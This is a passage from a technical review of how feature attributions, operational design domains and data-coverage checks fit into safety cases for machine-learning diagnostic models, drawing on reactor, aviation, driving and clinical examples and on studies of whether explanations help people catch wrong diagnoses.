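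Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of flowers to 0.00 on images of digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but that conclusion fits the larger datasets better than the small ones. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, though the disagreement doesn't show which ranking suits a given purpose.

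### A proof about the model, not the plant

A wrong diagnosis can have a valid explanation. Suppose operators lower the pressure for maintenance and the leak alarm sounds. The algorithm would prove that the alarm sounds at every pressure below 13 MPa. The wide interval might make the false alarm look dependable, but it only shows that the model would repeat the mistake over a large range.

Excluding the failed transmitter's 0 MPa, which also lies in this interval, takes a separate check against the training data.

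A guarantee can be stricter than necessary if it covers combinations of readings that cannot occur. Suppose an alarm sounds when the average of two pressure transmitters is below 13 MPa, and both read 12 MPa. If the second transmitter may read anything up to 20 MPa, the first reading alone does not guarantee the alarm, so the explanation has to include both. If an analyst added the condition that the transmitters agree to within 0.2 MPa, the first would be enough, and its interval would extend to just below 12.9 MPa.

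Such conditions shorten explanations and widen ranges, but the proof holds only while the conditions do. If the second transmitter drifts upwards, the two no longer agree, and the alarm may stop even though the first still reads 12. Before choosing the conditions, the analyst therefore has to decide under which sensor faults the guarantee should still hold.

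## Ranges supported by the training data

A proven range can include readings far from any in the training records, such as the failed transmitter's 0 MPa. Many different models can match the same records but give different diagnoses for readings outside them. Before relying on a diagnosis, engineers therefore have to compare the current combination of readings from all the sensors with the training data.

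### Combinations that single ranges miss

Suppose the leak alarm's training data form two groups. In normal operation, the pressure is 15 to 16 MPa and the level is 50% to 70%. During leaks, the pressure is 8 to 12 MPa and the level is 15% to 40%. Across both groups, the pressure ranges from 8 to 16 MPa and the level from 15% to 70%. A pressure of 15.5 MPa with a level of 20% lies inside both ranges, but no training record resembles that combination. The level transmitter may have failed, or the vessel may be draining while a controller holds the pressure. The alarm's score is 0.1, so it doesn't sound, but the training data don't support that result.

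With more sensors, the training data cover a smaller share of the possible combinations of readings. If each of 20 sensors can read low or high, there are more than a million combinations, and only a few of them occur in a plant. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, decided against setting a separate range for each input of a reactor model for a related reason. Physical laws connect the inputs, so changing one can violate those laws even if it stays within its range.

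Engineers can draw the boundary of the covered range in several ways:

- A box accepts every reading between each sensor's minimum and maximum.
- A convex hull is the smallest region without dents, holes or gaps that contains all the records.
- A density or kernel region accepts readings that lie close enough to the training records.
- An uncertainty-based detector runs several versions of the model and accepts a reading if their outputs nearly agree.

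The table applies them to three readings. Its last row assumes that the versions are neural networks trained on the two groups of records.

| Method | 15.5 MPa, level 20% | 13.5 MPa, level 45% | 0 MPa, level 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Convex hull | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Kernel region | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Uncertainty | depends on the networks | probably rejects | may accept |

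The hull includes 13.5 MPa because it covers the gap between the two groups. An error there would be serious, since the data in this example are consistent with any alarm limit between 12 and 15 MPa.

The networks would probably place that limit at different pressures and so disagree at 13.5 MPa. At 15.5 MPa and a 20% level, they disagree only if some learned to rely on the level. If all learned to rely on pressure, they agree that there is no leak, and the detector accepts a combination that nobody has recorded. They may also agree at 0 MPa, because it is even lower than the pressures in the leak records. Agreement between models is therefore only indirect evidence that the training data cover a reading.

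Kernel regions have the opposite weakness of rejecting valid states that are missing from the records. When there are many sensors, most valid states are missing.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) compares a kernel region with a convex hull on artificial data with a known true region. It measures overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. For two separate disks, which resemble the leak alarm's two groups, the overlap was 0.86 for the kernel region and 0.49 for the hull. For a ring with a small hole, the hull scored slightly higher, at 0.90 against 0.89, but its errors lay deep inside the hole, while the kernel region's errors formed a thin band along the edges.

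### Uncertainty estimates in a reactor model

Wang and colleagues studied a model from the nearly autonomous reactor control system of Lin and colleagues, described earlier. The model estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which the plant's sensors cannot measure directly, from 12 readings such as flow rates, coolant temperatures and pump speeds. The data came from simulated accidents at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II in which one coolant pump slows and a second may speed up to compensate.

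The detector uses the spread among *M* versions of the network:

σ = square root of [ (1/*M*) × sum over *m* of μ(*m*)² − μ² ]

Here μ(*m*) is the estimate from version *m*, and μ is the average of the estimates. If three versions give 600, 610 and 620 °C, σ is about 8 °C. The detector treats a reading as covered if σ does not exceed an uncertainty threshold.

Wang and colleagues produced the versions in three ways. Dropout switches off random units of a single network on each run. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds noise during training and keeps many of the resulting sets of weights. A deep ensemble trains several separate networks (ten in this study) from different starting weights.

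For scoring the detector, a reading counted as truly covered if the model's error was below a second threshold. The test therefore measures how well uncertainty predicts large errors. This is useful to an operator, but a reading far from any training record also counts as covered if the model happens to estimate it accurately.

The first case study trained simple networks on 42 accidents and tested them on 13 others. It set one threshold for uncertainty and one for error, each so that 99% of the training values fell below it. With dropout, the detector accepted 95% of the accurate estimates and rejected 98% of the inaccurate ones. Uncertainty was low at the start of most new accidents, while they still resembled the training accidents, and rose once the pumps behaved differently. A reading can thus leave the covered range partway through a fault, so checking it only at the start is not enough.

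The detector was weaker on small errors in familiar conditions. In four accidents similar to those in the training data, it accepted all 79 inaccurate estimates, though each was off by less than 5 °C.

The thresholds from the training data worked less well in the second case study, which used recurrent networks and more complicated accidents. The table shows the results for the best method, a deep ensemble whose networks also estimate the noise in the data.

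| Error threshold | Uncertainty threshold | Accurate, accepted | Accurate, rejected | Inaccurate, accepted | Inaccurate, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training data | From training data | 2,990 | 459 | 978 | 7,151 |
| 1.5 °C | Best value within the training range | 4,219 | 1,554 | 0 | 5,805 |
| 1.5 °C | Best value overall | 5,687 | 86 | 3 | 5,802 |

With the original thresholds, the detector accepted 12% of the inaccurate estimates. Part of the later improvement comes from raising the error threshold to 1.5 °C, which relabelled more than 2,300 estimates from "inaccurate" to "accurate" without changing the model.

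Wang and colleagues chose the uncertainty threshold by weighting each accepted inaccurate estimate three times as heavily as a rejected accurate one. The last row has a weighted total of 3 × 3 + 86 = 95, compared with 1,554 for the row above it. The last row would still have the lower total unless an accepted inaccurate estimate were weighted about 490 times as heavily as a rejected accurate one.

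However, its threshold is far above any uncertainty the networks showed on their training data, and Wang and colleagues advise caution with such values. They also tuned and scored the thresholds on the same 14 accidents, so new accidents would probably give worse results. The simulator supplied both the readings and the true temperatures, and the study did not test failed sensors.

### An operational design domain derived from records

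An operational design domain (ODD) documents the operating conditions for which a system or model is designed. Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, build one from collected data in five steps:

1. Separate the records that belong to the ODD from any that are known to lie outside it, and set aside some of the former for calibration.
2. Merge records that are identical at the resolution of the recording equipment.
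3. Place a kernel, a bell-shaped curve, on each remaining record. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record, so isolated records get narrow kernels.
4. Compute the score at each record known to lie outside. Where it is too high, shrink the kernels responsible.
5. Set the acceptance threshold using the records set aside in step 1.

The score, called affinity, combines the kernels:

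affinity(*x*) = 1 − product over all records *i* of (1 − *a*(*i*, *x*))

Here *a*(*i*, *x*) is 1 if the reading *x* equals record *i* and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If *a*(*i*, *x*) is 0.6 for one record, 0.5 for another and almost 0 for the rest, the reading's affinity is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The user chooses the share of valid readings, ε, that the ODD may wrongly exclude. With *n* records set aside, the threshold is their *k*-th lowest affinity, where *k* is ε × (*n* + 1) rounded down. For 99 records and an ε of 10%, *k* is 10. An ε of 1% requires at least 99 records.

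The method gives the same result for the same data regardless of record order, which makes it easier to audit. It does not describe the data more accurately than standard techniques, and on the artificial two-dimensional data, ordinary density estimates were slightly better at separating points inside the supported range from points outside it.

### The test on aircraft collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and the ODD of each was known from earlier research. They then classified a million new points per part, half drawn evenly from the known parameter ranges widened by 10% and half placed close to recorded states.

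More than 99% of the points that the method accepted lay inside the known ODD. But when allowed to exclude 10% of readings, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. These shares are below 90% because the 10% applies to readings that resemble the recorded states, and many of the test points lay in parts of the known ODD that the records did not cover.

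In a further test, they treated a dangerous region as outside the ODD. This region covered vertical separations of at most 300 feet with at most eight seconds until the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in the region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after step 4 used records from the region to shrink the kernels.

### What the guarantees assume

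The limit on wrong exclusions holds if future readings come from the same process as the records set aside. A worn pump or a new operating mode breaks this assumption. The way engineers split the data can also break it. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so if readings from the same run appear in both the set-aside records and the rest of the data, the calibration will look better than it should. Setting aside whole runs avoids this problem.

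The limit is also an average over all readings. If a rare fault makes up 1% of the records, an ODD that is allowed to exclude 10% could exclude every case of that fault. Engineers can check for this by counting exclusions separately for each fault class.

No comparable guarantee limits wrong inclusions. Step 4 keeps the affinity low at the outside records the developers supplied, but it does not protect against dangerous states missing from those records. Christensen and colleagues also prove that, under stated assumptions, the volume in which the derived and true regions differ shrinks to zero as records accumulate, but this does not establish how many records are enough. In an artificial test with five parameters and 1,000 records, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. Calibrated thresholds did much better, excluding at least 93.6% of outside points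 across three test regions, including the one with five parameters. A diagnostic model may have dozens of sensors, many more than the five parameters in that test.

Finally, the kernels treat sensors as locally independent. Two pressure transmitters that always agree violate this assumption. A wide enough kernel around a record of 12 and 12 MPa also covers 12 and 12.5 MPa, so the region may accept disagreements that never occurred. Adding the difference between the two readings as another input would probably help.

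### Domains written by experts, and EASA's requirements

Experts usually write an ODD early in development. They list the parameters with their permitted ranges, then describe how the parameters depend on one another, such as how a car's tightest turn depends on its speed. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) proposed a systematic way to choose and categorise these parameters for aircraft products that use machine learning. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems*, applied a step-by-step process to a collision avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use, though the added detail does not by itself show that the limits are right.

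Ranges set by experts and ranges derived from data have different errors. An engineer would include pressures between 12 and 15 MPa in the leak alarm's ODD, knowing that slow leaks can produce them. A data-derived ODD would omit them because no record supports the alarm there. If the level transmitter had failed unnoticed during data collection, the data-derived ODD would also include its false readings, which an engineer would exclude. Christensen and colleagues likewise warn that their ODD shows where data are dense, and that those regions may include unsafe conditions.

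Comparing the two versions of the ODD is therefore more useful than choosing one. If the experts' ODD covers conditions that are missing from the data, developers can collect more records or narrow the permitted use. If the data include records outside the experts' ODD, developers should check whether those records are faulty or the experts overlooked a condition.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires the limits to be explicit but, as Werner and colleagues note, gives developers little guidance on how to define an operational design domain. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Developers should control how they collect, select and label data, and show that the data are representative. The paper suggests that authorities ask where the domain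 ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests cover abnormal and edge cases. After deployment, someone must also detect data drift and falling performance.

As of December 2026, much of this framework is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new issue of its technical concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation. EASA took comments on it until 12 August, and its website still lists the paper as "Proposed Issue 3".

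### Where attributions help and where they mislead

Attributions can help developers decide where to collect data. Pressure ranks first in the leak alarm, and the score jumps on its response curve at 13 MPa, in the gap between the two groups of records. Records of slow leaks between 12 and 15 MPa would therefore probably improve the alarm more than more records of normal operation. A highly ranked sensor should also have tighter limits, since a small error in its reading can change the score a lot.

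Kernel methods usually rescale all sensors to a common range, so an unused sensor counts as much as an important one in the coverage check. If the humidity reached 95% for the first time, a kernel region might reject the reading, although humidity cannot affect the leak alarm. Humidity can safely be left out of the check here because the alarm's formula shows that humidity has no effect. For a neural network, an attribution of zero does not prove that a sensor has no effect, so the attribution ranking alone does not justify dropping the sensor from the check.

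Suppose a neural network replaces the leak alarm and also reads the coolant temperature, which stayed between 290 and 295 °C throughout the training data. One of the network's units outputs zero up to 300 °C and adds 0.02 to the score for every degree above that. Training could not correct this unit because no training record activated it. Temperature has an attribution of zero in every record and ranks last. At 330 °C, the unit adds 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 to the score and triggers the alarm on its own.

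The low rank shows only that temperature had no influence between 290 and 295 °C. An engineer who dropped temperature from the coverage check because of its low rank would remove the protection against this false alarm. A sensor whose readings barely varied in the training data needs a limit because nobody has measured its influence outside that range.

### Checking coverage before showing a diagnosis

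An attribution method divides up the score of any reading, covered or not, so its result can make a false alarm from a failed transmitter look well founded. A runtime check can prevent this by testing coverage first:

1. Check that each signal lies within its instrument range and that duplicate transmitters agree.
2. Compare all the readings together with the training data, using a kernel region, the spread among several models or both.
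3. If the readings pass, show the diagnosis and its attribution.
4. If they fail, withhold both, report that the readings are unfamiliar and leave the plant's conventional alarms running.

Using both tests in step 2 makes sense because each can catch problems the other misses. The kernel region would reject 0 MPa even if all the networks diagnosed a leak. The spread among networks can reveal an uncertain diagnosis close to recorded data, for instance near the boundary between two faults.

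The kernel test compares each reading with every stored record, so it may be slow on large datasets. Christensen and colleagues found that 5,000 of the 622,110 vertical collision-avoidance records gave almost the same agreement with the known ODD as the full set, so a subset may be enough.

When readings fail, the display can explain the rejection instead of the diagnosis. For a pressure of 15.5 MPa and a level of 20%, changing only the level to 60% or only the pressure to 10 MPa would make the readings similar to the training data. The operator then knows to check both transmitters.

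The check can also blank the display when a reading is valid. If it excludes 10% of valid readings and the model runs once a second, this would happen six times a minute on average. Requiring several failures in a row would make this less frequent but slow the response. Christensen and colleagues suggest warning zones based on the affinity, so that operators see a reading drift away from the data before it crosses the threshold.

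A diagnostic system must never present a failed range check as "no fault". A new type of fault will often produce readings unlike those in the training data, so a rejection should prompt an investigation.

Step 2 needs a different design for anomaly detectors. They learn only from normal operation, so a real anomaly usually lies outside their training data, and a check on all readings would suppress the alarms the detector is meant to raise. The check should cover only the conditions under which the detector learned what is normal, such as load, operating mode and outside temperature, and leave the readings that reveal faults to the detector.

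## What attributions can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a diagnostic model, the evidence includes error rates from tests, the results of simulated sensor failures and checks of data coverage. Developers may add a sensor ranking, and the argument that leads from the ranking to safety usually has four steps:

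1. The ranking correctly describes what the model computes.
2. The ranking matches what experts know about the fault.
3. The model therefore uses its sensors properly throughout its operating domain.
4. Operators can therefore rely on its diagnoses.

Developers can test steps 1 and 2 directly. Steps 3 and 4 do not follow from them.

### Testing each step

The deletion and retraining tests described earlier can check whether a ranking is faithful, but the result applies only to the network tested. A safety case therefore needs a new ranking after every update to the network. It must also state the baseline and the value function, because either choice can change the ranking.

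Agreement with experts is weak evidence for a ranking if the experts see it first. Suppose a model reads 14 sensors, and an engineer writes down beforehand five that should matter. The top three sensors in a random ranking would all be among those five in only 10 of 364 cases, or 3%. An engineer who starts from the finished ranking might find a reason for any of ten sensors, since most readings on a plant respond to most faults in some way. The engineer could then justify all of the top three in a random ranking in 120 of 364 cases, or 33%.

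Physical laws can establish in advance what attributions should show. In the thesis *Bridging the Gap*, Amin (2026) studied a model that predicts bearing wear in a pump. Amin sorted the data into categories using the pump affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power, then compared these with categories based on SHAP explanations.

Even a faithful ranking that matches expectations covers only the records used to compute it. Suppose a training error produces a second leak alarm that treats pressure as low only between 11 and 13 MPa. The only low pressure in the ten background records used earlier is 12 MPa, so on those records the faulty alarm has the same scores, Shapley values and perfect accuracy as the original. An expert would approve of both rankings. But if a large leak lowers the pressure to 10 MPa and the level to 35%, the original alarm's score is 1.0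 and the faulty alarm's is only 0.1, so the faulty alarm would fail to sound during the worst leaks. A response curve for pressure, or a single test record at 10 MPa, would reveal the error.

A model can also use its sensors properly and still be unreliable in service. Suppose the original leak alarm detects every leak but sounds in 1% of normal hours, for instance because operators have lowered the pressure for maintenance. If a leak occurs once in 10,000 hours, operators get about 100 false alarms for each real one. The alarm sounds only when the pressure reading is low, so pressure would rank first in every explanation, and the explanations would not help operators pick out the real leak. They would also look the same if the pressure transmitter had failed, so highly ranked sensors deserve stronger integrity checks, such as duplicate transmitters and more frequent calibration.

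### Why an implausible ranking reveals more

Suppose a neural network replaces the leak alarm, and a faithful attribution ranks humidity first. The network may have learned to recognise humid weather instead of leaks, perhaps because every leak in the training data happened in summer. The humidity ranking alone justifies an investigation. A plausible ranking is only weak evidence that a model is sound, because most sound models and many flawed ones would produce one.

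An implausible ranking can change the probability that a model is sound more than a plausible one does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidate models are sound, and that a ranking looks plausible for 95% of the sound models and 70% of the flawed ones. A plausible ranking then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 58%, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58. An implausible ranking lowers it to 14%, because 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14.

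An implausible ranking does not prove a fault, since the experts' expectations may be incomplete. In Shin and colleagues' reactor classifier, the three most relevant systems for a leaking steam generator tube included the low-pressure feedwater heaters. The plant's usual criteria for that event do not mention these heaters, but the disturbance could plausibly pass through them. The top three also included the essential service water system, which has no clear connection with the leak. That system was also in the top three for a loss of condenser vacuum, although it does not directly help to cool the condenser.

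Shin and colleagues built a model of the plant's mass and energy flows, which lists the paths along which the diagnosed event could spread. The operators' display shows only the systems on the path with the highest total relevance, so it leaves out the service water system. This spares operators a confusing entry, though Shin and colleagues have yet to evaluate the display's usability.

The repeated appearance of the service water system may be the most useful result for a safety case, because it could mean that the classifier depends on a quirk of the simulator. Developers should therefore examine the attributions before filtering them. The filter also starts from the diagnosis, so it would find a physically consistent path even if the diagnosis were wrong.

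### A safety argument for taking patients off ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) works out in detail where explanations fit into a safety argument. The paper's model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while removing it too late prolongs the patient's suffering and raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction is timely.

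Jia and colleagues compared six types of model by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random record from one class than to a random record from the other. A convolutional neural network reached 0.923. Logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, came second with 0.827, and a random forest came last with 0.748. They chose the network and accepted that it would need separate explanations. The AUC supports the safety requirement only indirectly, because it does not show how many patients the model would release too early at its threshold of 0.5.

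Jia and colleagues used one explanation method to help choose the training data. They trained the network once with and once without patients whose breathing tube doctors had to reinsert within 48 hours, and picked a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained with these patients wrongly judged the test patient ready to come off the ventilator. The researchers then estimated how much each training record had affected that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube again, so the researchers excluded this group from the training data. The finding fits the suspicion that these patients had come off the ventilator too early, but a single test patient is weak evidence for a decision about the whole training set.

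For the sensor ranking, they applied DeepLIFT and averaged the results over the dataset. The five highest-ranked inputs were:

1. the patient's level of sedation
2. the share of oxygen in the air supplied
3. the ventilator mode
4. the peak pressure while the patient breathes in
5. the pressure that the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath (PEEP)

Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. A published checklist for weaning, the process of taking a patient off a ventilator, also covers alertness, oxygen and PEEP. Jia and colleagues consulted clinicians, who found the ranking sensible, and concluded that the model had learned a valid clinical association.

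The ranking is less informative than this agreement suggests. It is based on comparisons with a reference patient who has the lowest value of every input in the dataset and almost certainly never existed. Jia and colleagues justify choosing DeepLIFT by its general advantages, such as its handling of saturation, but they report no test of whether the ranking is faithful to this network.

The agreement may also have arisen because the network learned to recognise that doctors had already begun to wean a patient. The training labels presumably record when doctors removed the tube, and doctors also control the ventilator mode. The ranking would look just as sensible, but the network's advice would be of little use to a doctor who was waiting for it before starting to wean.

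Jia and colleagues tested robustness by looking for counterfactuals, altered versions of a real record that receive a different prediction. They started from the record of a 78-year-old woman for whom the model recommended continued ventilation, as it does when its score is above 0.5.

| | Actual patient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |
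| Trial of breathing without help | no result | completed | completed | completed |
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of oxygen supplied | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

They conclude that at least five inputs have to change to reverse the prediction, which indicates robustness for this patient, but they add that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust. The figure of five is also uncertain, because the search found reversals with five changes but did not prove that four are too few. Proving that would require a solver like those described earlier. Some of the changes are also tiny, such as the fall in blood oxygen saturation from 98 to 96 in version 3.

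The altered records are more informative about the model than the count is. All three versions include a completed breathing trial and a different ventilator mode. Both reflect what doctors have done, which fits the suspicion that the network responds to their preparations. In versions 1 and 3, the patient still receives 100% oxygen, yet the model classifies the patient as ready. Oxygen ranks second overall and appears on the checklist, so clinicians should find out why the model can give it so little weight here, a question the ranking alone would not have prompted.

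Jia and colleagues present the whole argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Their main claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions.

| Claim | Evidence | Status in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | Not covered in the case study | Open |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUC of the six models | Supported |
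| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence of individual training records | Partly supported |
| The software is technically sound | Not covered in the case study | Open |
| The model performs well | AUC of the six models | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The model has learned a valid clinical association | DeepLIFT ranking, checklist and clinicians' opinions | Supported |

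The ranking therefore supports one of several claims and does not directly support the main claim. The diagram includes a claim that the choice of method is reasonable, but no separate claim that the ranking is faithful. Adding one would make the gap visible to a reviewer.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves. They do not consider their own evidence enough to justify using the model on patients, which will often require clinical trials. They also discuss the objection that an explanation describes what a model does without showing that the model is right to do it. In their view, clinicians have to make that judgement, and they can use the explanation to see what the model is doing.

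### Rankings and causal chains

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) started with what safety standards for automated driving require. They derived 19 criteria from four publications and assigned them to seven stages of development and use. They then asked whether the output of each explanation method could in principle meet each criterion, however well someone applied the method.

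One criterion requires a directed chain from a triggering condition to hazardous behaviour. SHAP does not meet it because a ranked list of features does not show which variables affect which. A structural causal model meets it because its diagram has arrows from causes to effects. The model also has an equation for each variable, so an analyst can use it to calculate the effects of a deliberate change.

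| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing, a second causal method | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons produced by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The advantage of causal methods depends on the stage. Priyadershi and colleagues gave two points for each criterion a method satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. For hazard identification, which has four criteria, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62% of the available points. The gap was 50% for data management and for incident investigation. Causal methods had no advantage in the other four stages. SHAP was admissible for defining safety requirements and for verification.

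These results depend partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the standards. They read "causal" as referring to the effects of deliberate changes and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, and all of them work for NVIDIA, which supplied the driving system and data for their experiment. They plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring.

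Their description of SHAP as purely associational also needs a qualification. Marginal SHAP values come from changing a model's inputs and recording the output, so they do describe what causes the model's score. But an investigator needs to know what causes the readings in the vehicle or plant, which these values don't show. In the earlier example of the failed level transmitter, SHAP correctly assigns the leak alarm's score to pressure, but that result gives no way to trace the alarm to the transmitter.

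The experiment shows that output of a suitable type can still be inaccurate. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven known disturbances, such as fog, rain and changes in brightness, to 1,996 recorded driving clips. At the strictest significance level, the fitted causal model recovered the effects of only three. It also recovered the effect of fog at a looser level, but never those of motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Yet a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. When they tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common one.

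In one clip, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth, and the causal model pointed to one of its effects. SHAP placed the actual disturbance among its top five inputs in 53% of comparable failures. These SHAP values explained a model that accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the path's deviation, so a better model might have given better rankings. Priyadershi and colleagues accept using SHAP to help choose what to investigate, provided nobody presents it as the causal evidence.

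Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, make a similar argument about industrial plants, without new experiments. They point out that two models can give the same diagnosis while one relies on how a fault spreads and the other on an accidental feature of the dataset. Testing accuracy on that dataset cannot distinguish them. They therefore want developers to check causal consistency as well, meaning whether the diagnosis separates the cause of a fault from its symptoms and follows a plausible path between them.

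Li and Groth's proposed remedy is to give diagnostic models a graph of the plant that contains engineering knowledge. The conclusions such a graph can support depend on what its links mean. A link between sensors whose readings rise and fall together may reflect a coincidence. A link that represents a pipe shows that two components are connected, but not that one affects the other. Links that represent delayed causal effects are closest to what an investigator needs, but they depend on good data and on assumptions that may be wrong. Li and Groth acknowledge that it was difficult to locate root causes even with a recent causal graph for nuclear plants. They regard the approach as a direction for research, and the three missing disturbances in the driving experiment support that caution.

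### Explanations as corroborating evidence

A proposal for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), gives explanations a more modest role, treating them as "corroborative rather than conclusive" evidence to be read alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher. The proposal is not an official NHS document, and nobody has yet tried it in live use.

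The proposal adds explanations to documents that NHS suppliers already have to produce, including the safety case itself and the hazard log, which records possible harms and the measures against them. Each explanation would include the model and data versions used to produce it and a measure of its stability.

In a simulated warning system for sepsis, SHAP values showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count and made little use of lactate and breathing rate. The safety team logged this as a hazard because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers then added data and retrained the model, which made the SHAP values more balanced. The team added the new values to the safety case as validation evidence.

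In this example, the skewed SHAP ranking gave a good reason to look for missed patients, but the balanced ranking does not show that the new model misses fewer of them. Showing that requires counting missed cases among patients with unusual symptoms. A hazard revealed by attributions should therefore stay open until a test of the model's errors shows that it has been resolved.

Gigiu also proposes monitoring rankings after deployment, so that a change triggers a review. This could work well while the model stays the same, because a new ranking then means the readings have changed. After retraining, the ranking may change by chance, as it did for the jet-engine networks, so the safety team would need to know how much rankings usually vary between training runs before deciding how large a change should trigger a review.

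A safety argument can also be made without explanations. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2024), in *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system*, list explainability as one of six components of trust in the reactor control system described earlier. But they evaluate only safety, using the system's development records, data coverage and comparisons between predicted and measured reactor states. If the current readings lie outside the covered range during such a comparison, the system treats its error as too large and commands a reactor shutdown, a safeguard that works even if nobody can explain the diagnosis.

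### Whether explanations help people catch wrong diagnoses

An explanation that proves little about a model may still be useful if it helps people notice the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two randomised experiments. Factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in pictures of electronic products, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. All participants saw a score from an AI model, and one group in each experiment also saw a heatmap of the image regions behind the score.

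| | Workers: score only | Workers: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty cases and on normal ones, improved with heatmaps in both experiments. Workers with heatmaps overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer. The radiologists' balanced accuracy still improved because they also followed more of the correct predictions.

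This benefit depends on how often the model is right. With the radiologists' figures, heatmaps increase the share of correct decisions only if the model is right in more than about 42% of cases. Below that, the extra wrong predictions the radiologists accept outnumber the extra correct ones they follow. A good diagnostic model is right far more often than that in normal service, but its accuracy could fall below 42% during a new type of fault or after a sensor failure, when operators most need to notice that it is wrong.

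The workers may have done better because they could easily check the heatmap by comparing each highlighted area with a reference picture of a faultless product and seeing the difference. An operator who learns that pressure contributed most to an alarm has no such reference. A reading from a duplicate transmitter or a plot of the normal trend could serve the same purpose, and a display should probably show one of them next to the ranking.

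Results from other studies are mixed. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding maps of the important image regions raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, by contrast, people who had made the same kind of mistake as the AI moved towards the right answer when they saw the explanation of its wrong prediction.

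*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the AI advice in the study was correct, so it cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* uses a more demanding design. In ten cases, the researchers randomly shuffled the contributions among the inputs without telling the clinicians who received the explanations. If people are as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations are persuading them without informing them.

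All these experiments concern medicine or visual inspection. A claim that sensor attributions help a plant's operators would need support from that plant's own simulator trial. The trial should include wrong diagnoses, failed sensors and shuffled explanations, and record how long operators take to notice each error.

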